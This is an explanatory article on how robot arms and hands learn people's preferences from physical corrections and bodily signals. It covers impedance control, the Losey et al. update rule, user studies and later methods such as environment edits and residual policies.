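# How robots learn what people want from physical corrections and bodily signals

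## What can a person's body tell a robot working beside them?

Physical human-robot interaction is the study of robots that people touch, or could touch, while both are working. Much of the research concerns safety, such as how a robot arm should react when someone bumps into it. Newer work treats the contact, and whatever else the person's body is doing, as information. A shove, a tired shoulder or a frown can show something about a person even when they have given no command. Engineers hope to use such signals to adapt the robot's behaviour to the people around it.

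A robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee from a cabinet down to a table, past a seated person. As the cup comes near, the person leans back, raises a hand, pauses for half a second, then presses the arm down towards the table. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly this scene as its running example and gives two reasons why the person might step in. The robot may be doing the job badly, by tilting the cup so far that coffee will spill, or it may be doing it in a way this particular person dislikes, by carrying the cup too high above the table.

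The lean is the hardest of the movements to read. The person may have leaned back because the cup came too close to their face, but people also lean back to make room or ease a stiff spine, so a robot can use the lean only if its designers assume that the robot caused it. During the pause, the person might be doubting whether to intervene, working out where to put a hand on a moving machine, or waiting to see whether the arm will correct itself, so using the pause requires a model of how long people take to decide. The push is better evidence, because it takes effort and acts directly on the motion. Even so, pressing down could mean "lower", "put it down now" or "get that away from me", and the person may tip the cup by accident while pressing on the arm. The robot's software can conclude that the person likes cups carried low only by assuming that the push was deliberate, that it was about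 height, and that the preference will last.

### Wants, strain and disapproval

A robot could try to infer from this scene what the person wants, how strained they are, and whether they disapprove of what the robot just did.

*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of contact between people and human-shaped robots, uses the word "intent" for what a person wants at several levels. The lowest level is the path or force the person has in mind for the next moment. Goals, such as turning left or handing something over, and roles, such as leading or following, come above that, and plans and preferences are at the top. The levels are easy to confuse. If the software mistakes a passing downward nudge for a lasting preference, the arm will carry every later cup low. If it makes the opposite mistake, the person has to push again each time.

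Strain is a condition of the body, and the person may have no opinion about it. It differs from effort and fatigue. *Effort* is the force or muscle activity a person is producing now. *Fatigue* is the loss of capacity to produce force, which builds up with effort and fades with rest. *Strain* is the load on the body from effort, fatigue and posture together. Someone who holds a drill at arm's length for three minutes exerts the same force at the end as at the start, but is more tired and more strained. Someone who has just bent double to look under a machine exerts little force and is not tired, but their back is still under load.

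Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023), in *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry*, distinguish external exposure, meaning the postures, movements and forces of the job, from internal exposure, meaning the forces and moments that result inside the body. An observer can score external exposure by eye, but measuring internal exposure requires sensors and a model of the body. The paper also distinguishes physical load from cognitive load, the amount of mental processing a task demands. Physical load is of great practical interest because, by a European Union agency's estimate cited in the paper, about three in five workers have a disorder of the muscles or joints.

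Disapproval is a reaction to something that has already happened, and it often conveys less information than a want. A frown can show that something is wrong without showing what should happen instead. It is a typical example of *implicit feedback*, a reaction that a person gives without meaning to instruct the robot. It may also have nothing to do with the robot, since the person may be frowning at a colleague or at the taste of their coffee.

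These conditions vary independently. A rested person may want the cup lower, and an exhausted one may be content with the robot. A worker may also disapprove of a movement that spares their back because it slows them down. The same signal can therefore reflect more than one of these conditions. For example, a feeble push may come from a weak preference or a tired arm.

### From sensor reading to robot action

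Whatever the target, the robot has to infer a bodily state from a sensor reading, infer a preference from that state, and choose an action based on the preference. It can make a mistake at each step, and the push on the arm provides an example of each.

The reading comes from sensors in the arm's joints, which measure torque, or turning force. The motors, the weight of the cup and friction all contribute to it, so software subtracts their estimated contributions and attributes the remainder to a person. If the cup is heavier than estimated, the remainder looks like a hand pressing down, even if nobody has touched the arm.

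Even if the robot correctly senses a hand pressing down, it can infer the wrong bodily state. It may detect a deliberate push when the person has lost their balance and grabbed the nearest solid object. The robot can also infer the wrong preference if it has no measure of what the person cares about. If someone pushes the arm because it blocks their view of a screen, a robot that measures only height and tilt may infer that they care about height. This is *misspecification*, and more data of the same kind does not fix it. Finally, the robot may estimate the preference correctly but act on it badly, for instance by choosing a low path that crosses an open laptop.

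When a robot measures strain, the least reliable step is often inferring what the person wants from their bodily state. A high fatigue reading does not show that the person wants help, since some people would rather finish the job and then rest.

Early errors are hard to catch later if each step passes only a single number to the next. Cardona and colleagues argue that the robot's controller should receive a measure of uncertainty with each estimate of intent, so that the robot can default to yielding to the person when confidence is low. They also report that researchers have mostly developed control, intent estimation and models of the human body separately. That makes it hard to tell how well a whole chain performs, even when each part has good results.

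The two reviews between them cover the following sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque sensors, or motor currents | Turning force at each robot joint, from which software estimates a push | Friction, unknown loads, contact with objects |
| Force sensors on the robot, in gloves or in shoe insoles | Push, pull or pressure at the point of contact | Noise and bias; sensor mats in gloves can shift and miss sideways force |
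| Electromyography (EMG) | Electrical activity of a muscle | Electrode placement, sweat, movement of the skin |
| Cameras and motion capture | Positions of body parts, joint angles, facial expression | Blocked views, lighting; the most accurate systems need markers on the body |
| Body-worn inertial sensors | Movement and orientation of the limbs | Drift, an error that grows with time |
| Eye tracking | Direction of gaze, blinks, pupil size | Lighting, poor calibration |
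| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, recorded at the scalp | Blinks, facial muscles, body movement, electrical interference |
| Heart and skin sensors | Timing of heartbeats; changes in skin conductance from sweating | Body movement, poor contact with the skin |

All of these devices record physical quantities such as forces, voltages and light, and software has to infer preferences or objections from these measurements.

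These signals also differ in when they become useful. Gaze often settles on a target before the hand moves, and EMG detects muscle activity before there is any measurable force. Force is the clearest evidence of what a person is trying to do at that instant, but a robot that relies on it alone has to wait until the person starts pushing. Cardona and colleagues therefore recommend that the robot make a provisional guess from the early signals and confirm it with force and motion.

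It is less clear how practical the early signals are. Lorenzini and colleagues describe remote infrared eye trackers as non-invasive and quick to calibrate, whereas Cardona and colleagues list eye trackers alongside EMG as potentially intrusive and in need of calibration. These descriptions probably differ partly because some trackers stand in the room and others are worn. Lorenzini and colleagues, whose survey covers the literature up to August 2022, call monitoring brain activity the most direct way to investigate mental processes, but judge EEG too vulnerable to noise and movement for industrial use.

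### How an arm gives way

Long before anyone tried to learn from pushes, robots needed a safe way to respond to them. A robot can resist the push and hold its course. It can go limp and let the person steer. The most common method, *impedance control*, lies between the two. The arm follows its planned path as if a spring and a damper joined it to that path, so that it gives under a push and then comes back. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues use, the motors apply

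$$u_r = B(\dot q_r - \dot q) + K(q_r - q)$$

where $q$ is the arm's actual position, $q_r$ is the position the plan calls for at that moment, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding speeds. $K$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and $B$ the strength of the damper. Suppose the tip of a stationary arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. A steady push of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, moves it 10 centimetres. With half the stiffness the same push moves it 20 centimetres. A humanoid has the added difficulty of keeping its balance while it yields.

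When the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to the original path. In the coffee scene, they would have to hold the arm down all the way to the table, and do the same for the next cup. Losey and colleagues object that such a robot treats every push as a disturbance. They argue that the planned path was the best one under the robot's current goals, so if a person deliberately pushes the arm off that path, the goals must be wrong. Their robot still uses impedance control during contact, but it also changes the path that the spring pulls the arm toward. The argument applies only to deliberate pushes. If a person merely brushes against the arm, their robot may learn something false, while a robot with only impedance control would just return to its path.

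### Objectives, features and noisy choices

To change the goals, the robot needs them in a form that it can adjust. A *feature* is one measurable aspect of a motion, such as the height of the cup above the table or the angle of its tilt. An *objective* gives each feature a weight. Losey and colleagues write the value of a moment in the task as

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

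where $\phi$ is the list of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The last term subtracts a penalty for the force $u_h$ that the person has to apply, because a good plan should not count on the person to move the robot.

A robot might have to choose between a high path that scores 0.8 for height and 0.1 for tilt, and a low path that scores 0.2 and 0.3. For someone whose weights are −3 for height and −1 for tilt, the high path totals −2.5 and the low path −0.9, so the low path is better. For someone who cares mostly about spills, with weights of −1 and −5, the totals are −1.3 and −1.7, so the high path is better. The robot should choose a different path for each person, but it cannot observe either set of weights.

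*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out an objective that would explain what a person does, the reverse of ordinary planning, which works out what to do from an objective. Usually the person demonstrates the whole task, sometimes by guiding the robot's limp arm through it, and the computer infers the objective afterwards. A push in mid-task is only a fragment of a demonstration. Inferring an objective from it is more useful than copying the corrected path, because an objective carries over to new situations. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot that someone has corrected towards one table will also pass closer to a second one. However, many objectives fit the same behaviour. For example, a person who likes cups low and a person who dislikes cups near their face may push in exactly the same way.

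People also make mistakes, so the inference needs some allowance for error. The usual choice is the *noisy-rational model*, also known as the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. For a person with weights $\theta$, it gives the probability of an action $u_h$ as

$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r + u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r + \tilde u_h;\,\theta)}\, d\tilde u_h}$$

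Here $x$ is the robot's state and $u_r$ is its action. $Q$ is the total value, by the person's own weights, of combining the person's action with the robot's now and having the robot behave ideally from then on. The denominator adds up the numerator over every action the person could have taken, $\tilde u_h$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Many versions also multiply $Q$ by a constant, often written $\beta$, which sets how reliably people pick the better action, with zero meaning that they choose at random.

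A small example shows how the formula turns a push into evidence. Suppose a person can press down, do nothing, or press sideways, and that these options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who likes cups low, but 0, 1 and 0 to someone who doesn't care about height, since pushing is a bother. The formula then gives a 67% chance of a downward press from the person who likes cups low and 21% from the person who doesn't care. If the robot starts with even odds, one downward press raises the probability that this person likes cups low to 76%. A second raises it to 91%, if the two presses are independent evidence. A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances in effect assigns every push the same probability whatever the person wants, so its estimate stays at 50% however often they push.

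The result depends on accurate inputs, but the penalty $\lambda$ on the person's force stays constant throughout a shift. As people tire, pushing takes more effort and they push less, so a robot with a fixed penalty will tend to conclude that they care less. A robot that learns during the task also needs a quicker rule, because a real arm and a real hand have a continuous range of possible motions, and working through all of them takes far longer than a push lasts.

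### Where robots share space with people

Most industrial robots are not built for this kind of contact. Factories had 5 million robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Many of these robots work behind fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms designed to operate near people, and they are a growing minority. Federation figures reported by plastech.biz put 2024 cobot sales at more than 64,500, nearly 12% of new installations. The share is higher in North America, where companies ordered 7,212 cobots in 2025, or 19.6% of all robots ordered, by the trade association A3's count in RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026).

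Outside the factory, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to a federation release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Nearly half of them move goods, and others guide visitors or clean floors. These robots share corridors and warehouses with people, though few of them need anyone to take hold of them. These counts don't show how many robots adjust their goals after a push or read signals from a worker's muscles.

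Buyers bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025. Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, quotes the federation's secretary general as saying that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data. She also said that carmakers, among the main early buyers, are testing fewer than ten humanoids in most pilots and a few dozen at most in others. Many current applications still need a human operator at the controls, according to the federation's September release. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to place up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

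## How does a push change what the robot tries to do?

An arm under impedance control returns to its old path when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the objective, so their robot changes the weights in that objective, plans a new path and follows it for the rest of the task. Their method needs several assumptions about why people push and what they want in order to infer new weights from the force at one instant.

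### The weights as a hidden quantity

Losey and colleagues divide the situation into a visible part, the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, and a hidden part, the person's weights $\theta$. They assume that $\theta$ stays the same during one task, although it may differ between people and days. Each push is an observation of $\theta$, and the noisy-rational model gives the probability of that push for any value of $\theta$.

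This makes the robot's problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of how to act when part of the situation is hidden. Solving it exactly would give the best possible response to a push, but the robot would have to keep a probability for every possible set of weights, revise them all after each push, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. It would also have to account for later pushes, because these move the arm and require effort from the person.

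Finding an exact solution takes far too long. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so a task with three features brings the total to 17 continuous quantities. The robot needs an answer within milliseconds, or seconds at most, while the person's hand is still on the arm. Losey and colleagues point out that solvers from 2017 could not find an exact solution within one second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state.

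The method simplifies the problem in three ways. First, the robot plans as if it will know the true weights from the next moment on, so it can estimate the weights and plan its motion separately. As a result, it never moves just to see how the person reacts, and its plans never rely on the person's help. Second, it keeps only the most probable set of weights, $\hat\theta$, so it has no record of how uncertain the estimate is. Third, it compares whole paths instead of working out the best action for every position the arm could be in, so it can use existing path-planning software.

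Losey and colleagues compared their fast method with a slower one that keeps the probabilities, using a simulation of a point carrying a cup across a plane. The slower method was feasible only because they allowed the weight just two possible values. When the simulated person behaved as the noisy-rational model predicts, the normalised regret, a measure of the reward lost compared with the ideal path, was 0.55 for the slower method and 0.62 for the fast one. They judged this difference negligible compared with the difference between either method and impedance control. Both methods plan as if the robot were about to learn the true weights, so the test does not show how much reward is lost by assuming this.

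### From one push to a whole path

A push happens at one instant, whereas the objective scores the whole path. The robot therefore has to guess which path the person would have preferred. This guess is the *intended trajectory*:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the planned path, written as a list of waypoints, and $\xi_h$ is the robot's estimate of the path the person wanted. $U_h$ is a list of the same length, with the force of the push at the current waypoint and zeros elsewhere. The number $\mu$ sets how far the path moves for a given force, and the matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push along the path.

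The result depends heavily on $A$. If $A$ treated each waypoint independently, only the pushed waypoint would move, and the path would have a spike. Losey and colleagues use a version that ties each waypoint to the ones before and after it and keeps the start and end fixed. For a path with five movable waypoints, the simplest such matrix has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side, and it produces a tent-shaped change. If a push lowers the second movable waypoint by 12 centimetres, the five waypoints move down by 6, 12, 9, 6 and 3 centimetres.

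The tent shape is an assumption about what people want. One person might press a cup down because they want it low all the way, and another only to get it under a lamp. The formula gives the same intended trajectory for both. It also can't represent preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near the table. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that these would need a different approach.

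### From the path to new weights

Let $\Phi(\xi)$ be the features added up over all the waypoints of a path, so that the path's total reward is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The noisy-rational model can now compare paths instead of single actions. For a person with weights $\theta$, the logarithm of the probability of the intended trajectory is roughly

$$\theta \cdot \left[ \Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r) \right] - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2$$

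The person is more likely to intend a trajectory that scores well by their weights, and less likely to intend one far from the planned path, since a larger change takes more pushing. Calculating the exact probability requires dividing by an integral over every path the person could have wanted. The term with $\Phi(\xi_r)$ comes from approximating that integral.

The robot begins with some initial weights $\hat\theta^0$ and assumes that the true ones lie near them, with probabilities that follow a bell curve of variance $\alpha$. After a series of pushes, the most probable weights are those that maximise

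$$\sum_{\tau} \theta \cdot \left( \Phi(\xi_h^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_r^\tau) \right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta^0 \rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ numbers the moments at which the person pushed. The sum is large for weights under which the intended trajectories beat the planned ones by a wide margin. On its own it could grow without limit as the weights grew, and the last term prevents this by holding them near their initial values. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives a simple rule for updating the weights after each push:

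$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha \left( \Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t) \right)$$

The robot raises a feature's weight if the feature's total is higher along the intended trajectory than along the planned one, and lowers the weight if the total is lower. To compute this change, the robot only has to total the features along both trajectories and subtract.

The constant $\alpha$ is both the learning rate and a measure of how unsure the designers are about the initial weights. One push can overturn the robot's objective when $\alpha$ is high, but the person has to push repeatedly when it is low. The effort penalty $\lambda$ drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$. A harder push still changes the weights more, because it bends the intended trajectory further. A person with weak or tired arms therefore teaches the robot less with each push.

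The derivation assumes only that the intended trajectory is better than the planned one, not that it is the best possible. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) also treats corrections as relative improvements and uses this to train more flexible models of what people value. The update rule ignores when the person stepped in, but *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses that timing as further evidence.

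Once the robot has new weights, it uses them to plan a new path, and impedance control pulls the arm towards that path. This cycle repeats at every timestep. Losey and colleagues plan each path from the original starting point, although planning from wherever the person has pushed the arm would save computing time. Starting from the original point keeps the arm resisting a little, so the person can feel where the robot is trying to go and whether it needs another push.

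### A cup carried too high

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup between two shelves, both 60 centimetres above a table, along a path of seven waypoints. One feature is the cup's height in metres, and its weight starts at 0. Another feature is the sum of the squared changes in height between consecutive waypoints. Its weight is fixed at −1, so smooth, level paths score higher, and the best path stays at 60 centimetres throughout.

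At waypoint 2 a person presses the cup down by 12 centimetres. Spreading the push along the path gives the tent shape described above. The heights along the planned path add up to 4.20 metres, and those along the intended trajectory to 3.84 metres. With a learning rate of one third, the new weight for height is

$$\hat\theta = 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}(3.84 - 4.20) = -0.12$$

The robot now looks for the path with the highest total reward under the new weight. It has to balance staying low against avoiding steep climbs and descents, so it chooses a path that dips smoothly.

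| Height in centimetres at waypoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Plan bent by the push | 60 | 54 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| Plan recomputed with the new weight | 60 | 45 | 36 | 33 | 36 | 45 | 60 |

Under the new weight, the total reward is −0.504 for the original plan, −0.472 for the bent plan and −0.441 for the recomputed plan. The bend fades with distance from the push, so at waypoint 5 the bent plan is only 3 centimetres below the original. The recomputed plan is 15 centimetres below the original there, because the weight applies equally to every waypoint. The weight also carries over to other tasks. If the next cup has to travel between shelves at 90 centimetres, the robot will plan a dip of 27 centimetres in the middle without another push. A robot that only bends its path has learned nothing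 it can apply to the new path.

The drawback of this reach is that the recomputed plan passes waypoint 2 at 36 centimetres, 12 centimetres lower than the person pushed the cup. If they wanted 48 centimetres, they now have to push upwards. A second identical push downwards would double the weight and bring the lowest point to 6 centimetres above the table. How well the method works therefore depends on whether the learning rate suits the person as well as the task.

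Losey and colleagues simulated a person who did not want a cup of coffee to pass over their laptop, and compared a robot that learned from corrections with one that only bent its path. After four corrections, the learning robot kept to the preferred path by itself. The other robot needed more corrections, each of which changed its path only locally. The researchers write in one sentence that learning took more effort from the person, but in their figure caption and conclusion they write that it took less, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

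Bending the path does have one advantage over learning, which is that it needs no features. If a person pushes for a reason that none of the robot's features captures, bending still moves the path to roughly where they pushed it, while learning may change a weight that was already right. That simulation could not show this advantage because the robot already had a feature for the laptop.

### A test with ten people

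For their first user study, Losey and colleagues recruited ten people from the University of California, Berkeley. The participants worked with a seven-joint JACO2 arm that had the wrong objective for carrying a cup. In one task it did not keep the cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with a learning arm and twice with an arm under impedance control. The order varied, and each run took 15 seconds. Before each task, the researchers showed the participant the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

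People used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning arm. The arm also came closer to the desired path, measured by comparing the relevant feature, such as height, with its value on that path. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur less than once in ten thousand times for each of the three measures. The tests appear to treat the 120 runs as independent, although they came from only ten people, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The participants' ratings, which were analyzed person by person, also favored the learning arm on most questions.

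| Average rating from 1 to 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could anticipate its response to my corrections | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The ratings for impedance control are low partly because one of the statements about understanding was that the robot had learned from the person's corrections, which an arm under impedance control cannot do. The learning arm's rating of 5.10 is more informative than the gap between the two arms' ratings, and it is good but well below the maximum.

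Learning did not make the robot more predictable. The difference between 4.90 and 4.70 could easily be due to chance, and there was no reliable difference in how surprising people found the robot's responses. One participant found that the learning arm seemed to "quickly figure out what I cared about". Another reported that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". A change of weights would feel like this to the person pushing, because a push in one place alters the path everywhere. People did slightly better on their second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

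The study shows that people can steer a robot towards a given objective by pushing it. The researchers chose and demonstrated that objective, so the study does not show that the robot can discover one that people bring themselves. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, although none had used this robot before. In each task, the robot had to learn only one weight, for a feature that it already had and that people could easily see, so it hardly mattered if a push accidentally changed something else. The study compared learning with impedance control alone, so the evidence that learning works better than bending the path comes from the simulation.

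### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes later methods that track uncertainty in the weights, handle noisy corrections better, or learn features the robot lacked. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), one of the methods that learn features, a person teaches a new feature by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to a spot away from it.

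All of these methods learn from the robot's movement. Ngui and colleagues object that this leaves too many possible explanations for a correction. When someone drags the robot's arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change the angle of its elbow. If a cup stands beside the laptop, the arm moves away from that too. Some preferences, such as wanting a cup further from the laptop, concern only the objects, and no movement of the arm can express them.

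Their alternative is to let the person correct the surroundings. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects around, until they find the motion acceptable. If they move the laptop out of the way but leave the cup where it is, the laptop must be what mattered, because the robot's motion hasn't changed. The person does this in extended reality, with virtual objects and a virtual robot, so no real laptop is at risk when the arm passes over it. They can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

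The software, FERRET, learns a feature from a series of such scenes by training a neural network to give lower and lower values as the scene goes from bad to acceptable. One version of the network receives the position of the robot's gripper relative to each object, along with labels such as "open" or "fragile". Moving a laptop to the left then changes the network's input in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so the network can learn from either kind of correction. Two other versions represent the scene as a graph, with links that let the network use the relationships between objects.

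Ngui and colleagues tested whether the networks could learn to avoid a laptop with a harmless cup next to it. When trained on corrections of the robot, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When trained on edits to the scene, the version with relative positions learned something close to the right feature. The graph versions learned to avoid too wide an area, and the older FERL method, whose input has too little information about the scene, could not connect the feature to the laptop. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph versions did best for the closed cup, with almost no error.

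These are early results. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, and they plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects. The experiments show that edits to a scene contain information that pushes lack, but they don't yet show that ordinary users would supply it in a usable form. The software also learns only the feature, not how much weight the person gives it. Ngui and colleagues propose estimating the weight from where people stop editing, because the robot's motion becomes just acceptable at that point.

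### Correcting robots that have no list of weights

Many newer robots run a *policy*, a neural network trained on demonstrations or in simulation that turns camera images, joint positions or both directly into movements. These robots do not plan from an explicit objective, so they have no weight for height that a push could reduce. Researchers instead use the push as a new training example, but they must then find a way to add a few corrections without damaging what the network can already do.

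In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a robot arm with a handle so that a person could push it while its policy kept running. The person feels the motion the policy is commanding and adjusts it slightly. The arm is fairly stiff, at about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons shifts it by about a centimetre. A button on the handle records when each correction begins and ends, and a force sensor measures contact with the objects. The researchers left the original policy unchanged and trained a second, much smaller network to add the kind of adjustments the person had made.

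They tested this on two tasks, with 150 demonstrations for each original policy and 50 episodes of correction. Success at flipping up books on a shelf rose from 40% to 100%, and success at fitting a belt onto two pulleys rose from 20% to 70%, in 20 trials per condition. Training the original policy further on the corrections alone lowered its success rate by 30 percentage points on the books and 15 on the belt, averaged over several ways of collecting corrections. Retraining it from scratch on the old and new data together changed little, because the old data outweighed the new.

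How people gave the corrections also mattered. When a person took over the arm completely, instead of pushing on it while the policy ran, the same small network did 45 points worse on the books and 30 points worse on the belt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt change of control, which adds unintended jerks to the data. They also recommend starting with a policy that succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

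Hands with several fingers are harder to correct, since a person can't easily guide five fingers at once. *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) lets the person select single fingers of a robot hand, which go soft while a policy trained in simulation keeps moving the others. For example, the person might pull the thumb back slightly so that an object can turn, then let go. In tests of flipping two objects, successes rose from 7 to 43 out of 50 attempts. In a second task, the hand's average progress towards a full turn of a screwdriver rose from 26% to 95.3%.

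The position a person moves a finger to does not show how hard the finger should press. Li and colleagues therefore measure the force at the fingertip and shift the recorded position slightly in the direction of that force, so that the target lies just inside the object. When the hand later works alone, each joint pulls towards its target like a spring, and the finger presses. Without this shift, the thumb sometimes let go too early, and success on one object fell from 9 in 10 attempts to 7 in 10.

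Correcting just one finger can take much less time than guiding the whole hand. To collect 30 usable examples of flipping a block, the person guided the thumb for a total of 2.4 minutes, compared with 13.2 minutes when they guided every movement by hand. These times exclude failed attempts and resets. The saving was smaller in other tasks, and with the smallest screwdriver the person guided at least one finger for 83.6% of the time.

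Li and colleagues also tested a small added network, like the one Xu and colleagues used, on the robot hand. With it, the hand flipped the block in 1 of 25 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the uncorrected policy and 20 of 25 for a new policy trained on the corrected runs. They do not present this as a controlled comparison, and controlling a hand that keeps making and breaking contact is a different problem from controlling an arm with a tool. Still, the results suggest that there is no single best way yet to turn a push into a change of policy.

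The largest pretrained robot policies are called vision-language-action models because they take both camera images and instructions in words. People can correct these policies without touching the robot. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) blends an operator's commands with the policy's and uses the resulting movements for further training. Williams, Yoo and colleagues (2025) use human corrections and the robot's own attempts to estimate how much each action helps or harms performance, then improve the policy with that estimate.

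In most of this work, the goal is fixed from the start. The book has to stand up and the screw has to turn no matter who is pushing, so the corrections improve the robot's skill but reveal little about anyone's preferences. A learned policy is also harder to transfer than a weight in an objective. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate policy for each object. If someone prefers cups to be kept low, a robot with an explicit objective can apply what it learns from one push to every later path, whereas a policy would probably need corrections in many different situations.

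Even so, physical guidance can be an efficient way to correct a robot. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) studied an arm that learned by trial and error to insert parts, such as memory modules, while a person stepped in when it went wrong. With the same control software, guiding the arm by hand required 34% to 64% fewer interventions than steering it with a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick. The final success rate and speed were about the same. All the data came from one trained operator, who knew which method was in use, and only the memory-module task had repeated runs.

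The robot arm uses the torques in its joints to estimate the force of the person's hand. While the person is guiding a part into its socket, the socket also pushes back, and the arm cannot separate that force from the person's.

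## Which part of a push did the person mean?

Even when a robot arm correctly measures the force of a person's hand, that force usually changes more aspects of the motion than the person intended. Someone who pushes a seven-jointed arm with one hand to lower a cup towards a table will probably also tip the cup slightly. The update rule in the previous section changes the weight of every feature whose total differs between the planned path and the intended trajectory. The robot therefore learns that this person wants cups carried low, but also wrongly learns that they want them tilted.

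Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. To address this, they change only one weight after each push, that of the feature the push altered most. They call this rule *one-at-a-time* learning and the original rule *all-at-once* learning.

### A push that lowers and tilts

In the earlier example, a push reduced the total height along the path by 0.36 metres. Suppose the robot also has a feature for tilt, which runs from 0 for an upright cup to 1 for a cup on its side. Its tilt weight starts at −0.50, which is right for this person. As they press down, they accidentally tip the cup by 9 degrees. Spreading the tilt along the path in the same way as the height raises the total for tilt by 0.30. With a learning rate of one third, the two rules give these weights:

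| | Height weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.50 |
| After all-at-once learning | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| After one-at-a-time learning | −0.12 | −0.50 |

Under all-at-once learning, five such pushes would bring the tilt weight to zero, and the robot would no longer try to keep the coffee in the cup. One-at-a-time learning avoids this, but only because 0.36 is larger than 0.30. If the person had tipped the cup by 12 degrees, the total for tilt would have risen by 0.40. The robot would then have raised the tilt weight to about −0.37 and learned nothing about height.

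The choice also depends on the units. If height were measured in centimetres, the same push would change the height total by 36, and the robot would choose height almost every time. Losey and colleagues therefore scale the features so that all of them are equally sensitive.

The rule is a shortcut for a longer calculation. If a perfectly accurate person wanted to change only the weight of feature $i$, their push should alter the feature totals in the same direction as a small change in that weight would. Losey and colleagues call this direction $J_i$ and make the probability of a push that changes the totals by $\Delta\Phi$ proportional to

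$$e^{|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|}$$

Calculating $J_i$ is too slow while someone is pushing, so the method assumes that changing one weight mainly affects its own feature. The feature the person most probably meant to correct is then the one with the largest change. The robot chooses again at every timestep, so the person can still correct several features during a task.

### One simulated person and twelve real ones

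Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation with three features: the length of the path, the height of the cup and its distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and had no preference about distance, but tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident. On average, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. With all-at-once learning, they had to undo what they had accidentally taught the robot at the start. When the simulated person pushed with perfect accuracy, the two rules did equally well.

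Twelve people from the Berkeley community then tried both rules on the JACO2 arm, in a two-by-two design. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which features the robot had and which rule it was using, but not how to push. The table compares one-at-a-time learning with all-at-once learning.

| | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
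|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No reliable difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Distance from the table on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The poor result for table distance is a problem for the rule, because height was the only thing people were trying to correct in that task. A possible reason, based on the worked example, is that whenever an accidental tilt outweighed the intended change in height, the robot updated the wrong weight and discarded the useful part of the push. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when people have several things to correct, but say its value in simple tasks is still unclear.

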